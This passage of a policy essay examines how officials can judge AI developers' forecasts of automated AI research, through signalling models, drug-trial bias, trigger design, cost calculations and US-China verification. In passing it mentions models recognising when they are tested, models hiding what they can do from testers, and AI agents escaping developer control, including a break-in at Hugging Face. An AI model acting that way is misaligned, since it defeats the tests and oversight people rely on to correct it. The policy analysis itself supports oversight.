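Even a sincere and accurate forecast can set the agenda by taking up time that officials would otherwise spend on the harms AI is already causing. Checking the forecast's accuracy would not reveal this problem.

Anthropic's prospectus gives some sign that the company adjusted its tone for investors. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz thought they downplayed the danger "quite a lot", because Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated most problems of controlling AI as ordinary. Both may be right, because Anthropic warned investors far more than other companies do, but less bluntly than its scientist Evan Hubinger had warned the public in September.

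### How much cheap talk can convey

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a well-informed speaker can convey through cheap talk to a listener who wants something different.

Suppose a developer knows that its research will become fully automated on a particular date in the next ten years, while the government considers every date in that period equally likely. The government wants to prepare for the true date, but the developer wants it to prepare for a date one year earlier. Each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the date it wants and the date the government prepares for.

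Suppose a company wants officials to plan for automation a year earlier than it expects. If officials believed exact dates, the company would always name one a year too early. Officials would learn to add a year, the company would name an even earlier date to compensate, and soon the dates would be uninformative. But the company can still credibly say whether automation will come within seven years or later. Officials who hear "within seven years" plan for the middle of that period, three and a half years away. If they hear "later", they plan for eight and a half. A company that expects automation in eight years wants them to plan for seven, which is much closer to eight and a half than to three and a half, so it has no reason to lie.

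In this model the company cannot credibly be any more precise. If it wanted the government to plan for a date at least two and a half years too early, officials could learn nothing from what it said. A vague forecast from a company with a stake can therefore deserve more trust than a precise one such as March 2028, at least when the only evidence is the company's word.

The model's assumption that the speaker knows the truth fits developers badly. Anthropic told investors in November that it had not always promptly noticed when its own model development sped up, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. A company that can be slow to notice an acceleration already under way is unlikely to know when a future one will start.

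Developers also speak to several audiences. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989) that a speaker can sometimes be more credible in public than in private, because a lie that pleases one audience would do the speaker too much harm with the other. Investors tend to reward a developer for predicting that research will be automated soon, while regulators may respond to the same prediction with new rules. By this reasoning, a developer's published forecast deserves more weight than the same forecast given privately to senators.

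Anthropic added a warning about accelerating progress to its prospectus on November 2. Investors can sue over false statements or important omissions in a prospectus, which makes companies less likely to invent risks but also encourages them to list every danger their lawyers can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. A sceptic could add, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) notes, that a prospectus is also a sales document and that a self-improving model is a good selling point.

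The new warning is still better evidence than most of the other risk factors. Anthropic added it a week after the first public version and attributed it to internal measurements, which an official could ask to see, and to its expectations for the next generation of models.

### What a costly step adds

Actions can be more convincing than words if people who don't mean what they say would lose by taking them. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explained how a degree could help employers identify able workers even if the workers learned nothing from it, provided that less able people found it harder to get one. A developer might similarly support its claim by doing something that would be foolish if automated research were far away.

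Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI research will be mostly automated in two years, and a company then says this will happen "soon". Suppose also that the company would say so 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and, because it likes attention, 60 percent of the time if it were false. In 100 such situations, the claim would be true in 20, and the company would make it in 18 of them. The claim would be false in the other 80, and the company would make it in 48 of them. The official should now believe the claim with a probability of 18 out of 66, or about 27 percent.

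The company might instead take a costly step, such as delaying a profitable model, with probability 0.3 if its claim were true and 0.05 if it were false. Out of 20 true cases and 80 false ones, it would take the step in six of the true cases and four of the false ones, so belief in the claim rises to 60 percent. The step is much more persuasive than the statement because a company with a false claim would hardly ever take it, even though a company with a true claim usually wouldn't either.

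| What the official learns | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company says "soon" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |
| The company says "not soon" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 6% |
| The company takes a costly step | 0.3 | 0.05 | 60% |
| It takes the step but had other motives for it | 0.45 | 0.2 | 36% |
| It takes the step but its leaders may be sincerely wrong | 0.25 | 0.15 | 29% |
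| Three companies say "soon" independently | 0.73 | 0.22 | 46% |
| Three companies say "soon", but two are copying the other | 0.9 | 0.6 | 27% |

A delay is much weaker evidence for the claim if the developer might have had other reasons for it, such as pleasing regulators or giving engineers time to fix security problems. Anthropic, for example, used its six-week training delay for security work that it may have needed anyway. If such reasons add 0.15 to the probability of a delay whether or not the claim is true, belief in the claim rises only to 36 percent.

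A costly step shows only that the company's leaders believe the claim. Suppose they have an 80 percent chance of believing it if it is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false. Suppose also that they have a 30 percent chance of taking the step if they believe the claim and a 5 percent chance if they do not. Seeing the step then raises the probability the official gives the claim to only 29 percent, barely more than after the company's unsupported word. The leaders' forecasting ability therefore matters as much as their sincerity.

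Anthropic's large spending commitments suggest that it expects strong demand for AI, but they provide little evidence about whether AI research will be automated in the next two years. Much of the spending extends to 2045, according to Observer, and a company would need the computers to serve customers even if people continued to do all the research.

Anthropic has also kept to a stated principle at a loss to itself. In February Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of its models, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Nolan reports. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise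 on AI safety after record IPO*). The earlier refusal makes this pledge more believable, but making the pledge required no sacrifice, and he gave no test of when a model would be safe enough. The seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes, so ordinary shareholders cannot force them to break or keep it. An official can learn something about Anthropic's character from the refusal, but not when AI will do its research.

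### Why several companies are not several witnesses

If three companies say "soon", the official's belief rises to 46 percent if each reached that view from its own evidence, but stays at 27 percent if two of them are only repeating the third. Real developers are somewhere between these cases. Each has its own internal data, but they follow the same public benchmarks, hire one another's researchers, and would seem to be lagging if they gave a much later date than their rivals.

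Some AI developers also own shares in their competitors. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought another $26 billion of shares in a private sale. When Google or Microsoft agrees with Anthropic about the future of AI, officials are therefore hearing from a company that invests in Anthropic as well as competing with it.

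Academic papers can also have authors who work for AI developers. Chan and colleagues include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as university researchers, and their account of how far AI has automated research relies heavily on the companies' own figures. The paper is therefore not independent confirmation of those figures, though its analysis may be sound.

More than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter asking the government to help build the tools for pacing, so the concern is common among people who see the work up close. But the Institute for Progress found that the letter gave no specific justification for its claim that companies were close to fully automating their research. Without knowing what each person had seen, an official cannot tell whether the signatories made separate observations or relied on the same few.

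### Admissions, replication and track records

The companies' admissions of weakness are fairly credible, for the same reason that courts sometimes admit an out-of-court statement so damaging to the speaker that only someone who believed it would have said it. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Anthropic similarly conceded that its count of merged code overstated its productivity gain. In the example, if a company inclined to say "soon" said "not soon," the official's belief would fall from 20 percent to 6 percent.

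It is hard to decide which statements damage a developer's interests. A warning that a product may be dangerous hurts a carmaker, but it may attract investors to an AI developer because it also implies that the product is powerful. Developers' statements about weak models, missed deadlines and poor results are usually safer to treat as admissions than their statements about danger.

Independent replication avoids the question of a developer's motives because it tests whether the measurement itself is correct. METR's study of Anthropic came closest to this, but its researchers needed the company's permission to enter, and any outsider repeating the study would need it too. No one can check a forecast this way until its date arrives.

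An official can at least check how earlier forecasts turned out. Amodei was right that AI would write more code, but he expected it to happen sooner than it did. OpenAI probably met a loosely defined target. Two or three results like these can't show how reliable a developer is. The forecasts were also about engineering and AI-assisted research, and a developer who predicted those well might still be wrong about AI doing research without people.

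### What happened with drug trials

Medicine has the longest experience with research funded by companies that sell the product being studied. In *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed studies that compared manufacturer-funded drug and device research with other research. Sponsored studies were about a third more likely to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. But they did about as well on the usual measures of quality, so checking for careless methods alone would not have revealed the bias.

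A drug company can bias the evidence for its product before a trial begins, by choosing a weak drug for comparison, and after the trial ends, by deciding whether to publish the results. AI companies make similar choices. When Anthropic compared Claude's judgement with that of its researchers, it looked only at moments when the researchers had gone wrong. Anthropic disclosed this, but an official would also want to know which tests the company ran and did not publish.

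Lundh and colleagues could measure the bias in medicine because independent scientists had tested many of the same kinds of product. But hardly any independent studies have examined automation inside AI companies, so nobody can calculate how much to discount developers' claims about it.

### Marketing or inside knowledge

The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that AGI has become an argument that overrides all others. If a technology might cure every disease, or end humanity, then electricity bills, labour rights and competition law all seem minor. Companies can use this argument, even if their executives sincerely believe it, to win public support for their infrastructure and avoid questions about their present conduct.

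In *Is AI Progress Slowing Down?* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University cite the industry's years of overoptimism about self-driving cars as another reason to distrust insiders' predictions. They also argue that a company's secret knowledge puts it at most a few months ahead of outsiders, which matters little in a three-year forecast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because people and institutions adopt new technology slowly.

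These arguments make a good case for treating an executive's predicted date for automated AI research as advertising. The companies worded their forecasts flexibly, judged for themselves whether they had met them, and raised record sums while the public was discussing them. Anthropic told investors that an estimate of $22.5 trillion for AI's cumulative economic impact through 2031 was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

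The best reason to trust insiders is that the question is about what happens inside their companies. The companies hold most of the relevant data and, as Chan and colleagues point out, know their own methods of work better than anyone else. The Hugging Face break-in and METR's study of Anthropic supported this in 2026, since both revealed things that public models had not. Jacob Coxon also continued to warn about the danger as he left the industry.

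Narayanan and his co-authors estimated that insiders were a few months ahead of outsiders in knowing what models can do, which was reasonable in 2024. But outsiders mostly have no data on how companies do their research. Even an insider with perfect data about today's research does not know how quickly ideas will get harder to find or whether computing power will hold progress back. Officials should therefore give much more weight to developers' specific reports about current work than to their predictions of dates several years away, and both kinds of claim need outside checks.

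### A motive is not a refutation

The fact that a speaker profits from a claim does not show that the claim is false. In the worked example, suppose the company would say "soon" with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true. Its statement would then provide no information, and the official's belief would stay at 20 percent. The belief would drop below 20 percent only if the company were more likely to say "soon" when it was false than when it was true, as a failing company might be if it had nothing else to offer investors.

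Anyone who dismissed developers' claims about code because the developers had a stake in them would have been badly wrong, since Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Developers also have an interest in telling regulators that people are still in control, and that may be true as well. A developer's stake in a claim is a reason to look for other evidence. The problem with von der Leyen's reliance on three chief executives was that nobody in the Commission seemed to have looked for any.

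### Questions for an official to ask

These questions apply to any developer's claim that AI will soon do AI research:

- What would an outsider see if the claim were true, and by what date?
- Is the company describing work it has already measured, or predicting what will happen?
- Would it have said the same thing if the claim were false?
- What has it told investors, regulators and its own staff about the same subject, and do the accounts match?
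- What did it give up because it believed the claim, and did it have another reason to do so?
- Do the people who agree with it have their own data, or are they repeating the company's? Do they own its shares?
- Which tests did the company run and leave out of its report?
- What happened to its earlier forecasts, by the definitions it gave at the time?
- Which records will it let an independent examiner see this month?

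## Whether to act before the evidence is settled

An official who asks a developer all these questions may have to decide before the answers arrive. The first International AI Safety Report called this problem the evidence dilemma. Governments that act on limited evidence may adopt measures that turn out to be "ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in what AI can do may leave them unprepared, or even unable to prevent harm.

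In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added that acting too early may entrench ineffective measures. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of home taping, which Congress regulated in 1992. The spread of personal computers soon made most of that law obsolete.

### Why automated research makes the dilemma worse

Congress is slow even when a technology is developing at a steady pace. Winter and Bullock note that only 27 bills became law in 2023. Suppose it takes 18 months to pass an AI law and put it into effect. If automated research tripled the pace of AI progress at the start of that period, AI would advance as much before the law applied as it would in four and a half years at the current pace. The Institute for Progress considers a more extreme possibility, in which leaps as large as Claude Mythos's in hacking come every week or even every day.

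*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, a 2025 paper, argues that by the time regulators can show that AI has crossed a dangerous threshold, intervening may cost more or achieve less. It recommends that regulators sometimes rely on earlier, incomplete information, especially about risks that could spread exponentially.

But fast progress also makes early rules more likely to fail to cover the models they were meant for. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that a few months later DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. That figure leaves out the cost of earlier experiments, but the bill's threshold would still have quickly become outdated.

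### Waiting for harm and building resilience

Some people want governments to wait to act until AI has done demonstrable harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a varied group who oppose strict rules without compelling evidence. One is Jacob Helberg, who thought there was too little evidence of AI discrimination to justify new policy. He had applied a lower standard as a commissioner, when he backed a national race to AGI on thin evidence about China.

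In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI changes society over decades, governments will have time to notice harms and correct them. They still want governments to build resilience in the meantime, which means making society better at absorbing shocks whatever their cause. Stronger computer security, for example, helps against human hackers as well as AI agents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of them could then do much more damage. They also support collecting better evidence.

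This approach works best when small harms come before large ones. The break-in at Hugging Face did limited damage and made officials take rogue agents more seriously. Automated research may do no visible harm until people can no longer supervise it.

Waiting can also prevent governments from getting the evidence they are waiting for, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues. If legislators demand proof of danger before they require disclosure, they may never see the company records that could provide it. A high standard of proof makes more sense for a ban than for a reporting rule.

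### Preparing powers and using them on a trigger

With an if-then commitment, a company or regulator decides in advance what to do if an AI model gains a particular ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) gives the example of a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer would have to make sure that users could not get this help and that terrorists could not steal the model. A developer that could not do so should not deploy or even store the model.

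This idea can appeal to people with very different expectations. Those who think the ability is imminent get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive have to accept little more than some tests. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

He also acknowledges that testers can probably never rule out that a model has a dangerous ability, and that voluntary promises are unlikely to stop companies from pursuing large profits. He suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause for a company whose less careful rival is about to overtake it. When several developers are as closely matched as they were in 2026, one company's refusal to comply could release all the others from their commitments.

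Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than risks that build up through many small events. People could lose control of AI research suddenly or gradually, so a commitment about one dangerous ability would cover only part of the problem.

Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, propose broader preparations, which they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid overregulation for now while quickly building the institutions, sources of information and legal powers they might need later. The argument rests on four assumptions:

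- AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and there is a real possibility of this within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their benefits and risks.
- A technology with major military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the capacity to provide it.

The case against waiting assumes that agencies need time to hire experts and set up secure reporting. If they could do both in a week, they could safely wait until the need was obvious. Winter and Bullock therefore want reporting duties, whistleblower protections, better security at developers and more technical staff in government. Bullock (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

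The Institute for Progress also favours preparation, and sets five criteria for early measures. They should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves unlikely or harmless
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
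- avoid creating a regulatory system that people are likely to misuse

The Institute for Progress's version of pacing would begin only when automated research crossed a threshold for severe risk. The government would then encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to work such as serving customers, developing applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defences. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute does not think current automation justifies this step, but it wants the plan ready because a frightened public might otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

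A later government could misuse the powers created to prepare for automated AI research. Winter and Bullock argue that the measures they chose do not lend themselves to abuse, and they deliberately left out wider emergency powers. Clark, in *Import AI 456*, supports their recommendations but replies that a motivated government can often stretch a power further than its drafters imagined. His company has reason to worry, since the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to its models in June.

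### Restraining first and relaxing later

Supporters of bans want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, as Khanna's bill and the Sanders and Casar bill would require in different ways. They reason that a government can end an unnecessary pause but cannot undo a catastrophe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) connects this view to the precautionary principle in international law, which allows action against a serious threat before the science is certain. It discusses whether the principle obliges governments to regulate or only justifies regulation. If it only justifies regulation, legislators still have to weigh the costs.

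Winter and Bullock object that the strictest form of the principle would block transformative AI for the foreseeable future, since every revolutionary technology carries some risk. Delay could also do irreversible harm if AI would have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. They add that regulations tend to last longer than people expect, so it is risky to count on relaxing them later.

An expiry date would help, but legislators would still need to know what evidence of safety to accept. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a developer might be unable to prove that a safe system was safe. A temporary restriction could then become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

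### A break-even calculation

A measure is worth its cost if that cost is less than the chance of a loss multiplied by the size of the loss and the share of it that the measure would prevent. Suppose automated research might cause a loss of 200 units. A disclosure law that costs 1 unit and cuts the loss by 10 percent would save 20 units if the danger were real, so it is worth its cost if the chance of the loss is above 5 percent. A ban that costs 50 units and cuts the loss by 60 percent would save 120 units, so it is worth its cost only if the chance is above about 42 percent.

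| Chance of the loss | Expected net benefit of disclosure | Expected net benefit of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.6 | −47.6 |
| 10% | +1 | −38 |
| 30% | +5 | −14 |
| 60% | +11 | +22 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why people who disagree about timelines can agree on disclosure. Someone who expects automated research within two years will usually put the chance of a loss in the next few years higher than someone who expects automation in twenty. If the first person's estimate is 60 percent and the second's is 10 percent, both should support the disclosure law, but only the first should support the ban.

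In a draft of their essay, Winter and Bullock argued that preparation would be worthwhile even with a 95 percent chance that the money was wasted. That holds if the preparation would save more than 20 times its cost if it worked.

The same figures can be used to compare an immediate ban with a trigger, under which the government spends 1 unit on monitoring and imposes the ban only if monitoring gives a warning. In this example, if the danger is real, the warning comes in time in half of cases. If it is not, there is a one in ten chance of a false alarm, which leads to a needless ban. Someone who puts the danger at 30 percent should expect a net gain of 6 units from the trigger and a loss of 14 from an immediate ban. At 60 percent, the expected gain is 18 units from the trigger and 22 from an immediate ban. The trigger would become the better choice at 60 percent if the warning came in time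 in at least six out of ten cases. People who agree on how likely the danger is can therefore still disagree about an immediate ban, because they differ over how likely monitoring is to give warning in time.

The calculation leaves out, or hides, several things that matter:

- **Forgone benefits.** Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases might put the cost of a ban at 150 units. That is more than the 120 it could save, so this person would oppose it even if the danger were certain.
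- **Irreversible loss.** Human extinction would be far worse than a loss of 200 units. If it counted as 20,000, the ban would pay at a chance of about 0.4 percent, and the decision would depend on a tiny probability that nobody can estimate well.
- **Abuse of powers.** Suppose a shutdown power has the same direct cost and benefit as the disclosure law, but also a 5 percent chance of abuse that would cost 100 units. Its expected cost is then 6 units, and the danger has to be above 30 percent for it to pay.

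### What could serve as a trigger

A government that relies on a trigger has to choose one that outsiders can observe in time to act. Each obvious candidate has a weakness.

| Possible trigger | Who would have to observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats skilled people at month-long research projects | Testers with access to unreleased models | Such tests are slow, and a model may hide what it can do |
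| AI improves much faster without a matching rise in computing power | Auditors who can see training records | The acceleration has already begun |
| People stop checking most of the AI's changes to training software | Inspectors inside the company | Staff can approve changes without reading them |
| AI agents escape their developer's control | The developer, a victim or a whistleblower | The first escape could be a disastrous one |

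A trigger also has to leave time to respond. Karnofsky recommends starting safeguards when a model gets close to a dangerous ability. Suppose officials want safeguards in place before AI can do month-long projects, which take a person about 160 hours, and need six months to prepare them. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, they have to start preparing when AI can do tasks of about 57 hours, or 40 hours if it doubles every three months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, so with its current tasks it could not tell officials when AI had reached either length.

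CSET warns that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Legislators would therefore do better to combine several triggers than to rely on one. They would also need observers who do not work for the developer. Bengio and colleagues found no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before it releases a model. The Institute for Progress wants the government's AI testing centre to draw up thresholds with advice from companies and outside evaluators.

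Somebody must then have the authority to act on what the observers find. Bullock concedes that people may disagree about when AI is advanced enough to require regulation. If officials have complete discretion, they can ignore a warning or invent one. An automatic rule avoids this but can take effect by mistake. A law could combine the two by imposing a brief limit automatically and letting an agency lift the limit if it published its reasons.

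The law would also have to specify whose measurements count. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks suggest AI began improving faster with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A limit might already have taken effect if it were tied to Anthropic's figures, but not if it were tied to Epoch's.

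## Whether restraint would hand the lead to China

A limit that depends on a trigger would slow American companies just as AI research sped up, and many opponents of limits fear that China would then overtake them. Amodei shares some of that fear. In November he rejected a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", Common Dreams reported. He still wanted a waiting period, which assumes that American companies are far enough ahead to wait without losing their lead or that China would also slow down. Supporters of a race assume that China wants to build the most advanced AI first and would keep going if the United States held back.

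### How far behind China is

Estimates of America's lead over China run from about four months to a year, partly because they measure different things. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that a Chinese company might catch up around six months into an American pause. The institute wants to stop superintelligence until people know how to control it.

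| Source | Gap | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | About 4 months | Open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months | Cyber tasks only |
| Scher and colleagues | About 6 months | Time for the nearest Chinese company to catch up if only the United States paused |
| Amodei | 6 to 12 months | His overall judgement |

Epoch's figure is relevant because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. But companies in both countries have unreleased models, so the real gap could be larger or smaller. Amodei knows more than most people about the most advanced American models, but no more than other outsiders about unreleased Chinese ones. None of these figures measures how good Chinese AI is at AI research.

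Limited access to chips may hold China back more than the quality of its models. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, Lau and colleagues report. On November 16 the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. If automated research needs a lot of computing power for experiments, a Chinese company with an equally good model would still progress more slowly.

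The Institute for Progress wants tighter chip controls so that the United States has more time to manage the risks of automated research. On this view, controls on China make restraint at home less risky. But the controls also encourage China to make its own chips, as Trump has acknowledged and Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) predict.

### What a waiting period would use up

Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total. That is slightly longer than Epoch's estimate of the lead over China, and between a third and 70 percent of Amodei's. By the same reasoning, a 90-day wait would delay it by about six months, which would use up the lead on every estimate except the higher ones from Amodei and the British institute.

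This comparison assumes that Chinese developers would keep progressing at the same speed. They might slow down if they learn a lot from American models. The Institute for Progress wants the government to help companies prevent "adversarial distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, slower American progress would give them less to copy.

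A badly written waiting period could give Chinese developers an advantage. Suppose an American company starts selling a new model on the day it finishes training it, but has to wait 60 days before using it for research. A Chinese developer that got an account could use the model for research immediately. Legislators could prevent this by making the company delay the model's release as well, but the public would then have to wait for its benefits.

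### When a small lead grows

A four-month lead matters much more if AI progress starts to speed up AI research. Suppose software quality at first doubles in 4.5 months, then accelerates as in Chan and colleagues' model, and a Chinese company follows the same path four months behind the American leader. The table shows how many times better the leader's software would be with that lead, and with a lead that a delay had cut to two months.

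| Months after the leader automates its research | Four-month lead | Two-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 12 | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| 16 | 9.7 times | 4.0 times |

If progress continued at its present pace instead, the advantage would stay at 1.9 or 1.4 times. A two-month delay would then be a modest loss that the leader might recover later. If progress accelerated, the leader would lose more than half of a very large advantage through the same delay. A delay of more than four months would put the Chinese company ahead, and its lead would keep growing.

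This is the best argument against unilateral restraint by the United States. It depends on r, the returns to research effort, being above 1, which the historical evidence does not settle. The calculation also assumes that both companies have enough chips and that the leader can control what it builds; without that control, a tenfold advantage in software is no protection.

The same numbers should worry Chinese officials. If they expect a four-month gap to become a tenfold one, they have a reason to race, sabotage American data centres or seek an agreement. An American government that wants an agreement has to offer terms that China would prefer to racing or sabotage.

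### What Beijing says it wants

China's main AI policy, "AI Plus", aims to spread the technology through industry, science, public services and daily life. The State Council, China's cabinet, published it in August 2025. Its targets are for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. This fits poorly with the Commission's 2024 claim that the United States was in a race for AGI, although a government can pursue wide adoption and a secret research programme at the same time.

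Chinese officials also discuss the danger of losing control of AI. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards body published in September 2025, lists loss of control as a risk of advanced AI and makes preventing it a principle. The framework is guidance and does not legally limit self-improving AI. In November 2026, President Xi Jinping told Trump that the two countries should work together to ensure AI "always remains under human control", according to the state newspaper Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

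Xi loses nothing by saying this, so it is weak evidence that he would accept inspectors in Chinese data centres. It is better evidence that Beijing would not dismiss an American proposal about human control as absurd. Some Chinese specialists doubt Washington's motives. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said the United States seemed to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That description fits what Bessent and Trump have said. Trump told reporters after the November meeting, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his abbreviation for super intelligence.

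Some Chinese companies have more ambitious goals than those in the government's published plans. DeepSeek says its goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence, and described a final stage in which AI improves itself.

It is hard to tell from these statements how much of their research the companies have automated. If Chinese developers are also between four and twelve months behind Anthropic in automating research, AI could lead anywhere from about 1 percent to about a quarter of their research. That range is almost useless for policy, and it is so wide because Anthropic's own share rose quickly between March and August. The Institute for Progress recommends that American intelligence agencies get better at collecting and analysing information about foreign AI development.

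### The talks

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have run an unofficial dialogue on AI since 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026).

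After Xi visited Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the announcement did not define an incident. According to Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese account of their talks used "AI dialogue". The difference may be harmless in a conversation, but it could matter a great deal in a binding agreement, because a limit on superintelligence would cover very different systems from a limit on all AI.

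The White House had promised another exchange by November. On November 19 Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is unconfirmed whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though he had often warned that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the governments would negotiate them.

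Bessent described one more specific result, an understanding that people must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. The understanding concerns how armies use AI, so it would not affect a company that let AI design its next model.

Earlier in November Bessent had said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models "before their release", as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Like the American testing programme, such tests might not cover models that companies use only for their own research. The incident channel could be more useful, because agents that escape from a laboratory may attack computers in another country, and a quick explanation could stop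 a government from mistaking the attack for an act of war.

Anything stronger faces considerable political obstacles. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

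### How each side could check the other

Neither government would accept a mutual limit without a way to detect cheating. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on the fact that training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A coalition led by the United States and China would first find the chips, using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and inspections. It would then sort training runs by size:

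- Nobody could carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The upper threshold is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill. DeepSeek's R1 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, would have been illegal.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. If each chip managed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 hidden chips would take about a week to reach the lower threshold, above which training would need approval, and about two years to reach the upper one, above which it would be forbidden. Somebody could therefore break the approval rule in secret fairly easily, but a forbidden training run would take a long time or require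 many more hidden chips.

Inspectors would initially need physical access to the chips to tell whether a company was training a new model or running an existing one. This distinction would help enforce a ban on large training runs but not Amodei's waiting period so much, because a model designing experiments runs in much the same way as one answering customers' questions. To find out whether a company had used a new model for research too early, inspectors would have to see what the model was working on, which would expose far more commercial and military secrets. A waiting period is easier than a ban to enforce domestically, where evaluators can work inside the company, but it would probably be harder to verify between rivals.

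Better algorithms would gradually weaken these thresholds, as they would the FRONTIER Act's. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban some AI research, drawing on countries' experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. But a few people with a small number of chips can work on an algorithm, and automated research would require even fewer people. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make their agreement less effective, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also accept that the United States would give up its lead under the agreement, and that sensitive information might leak.

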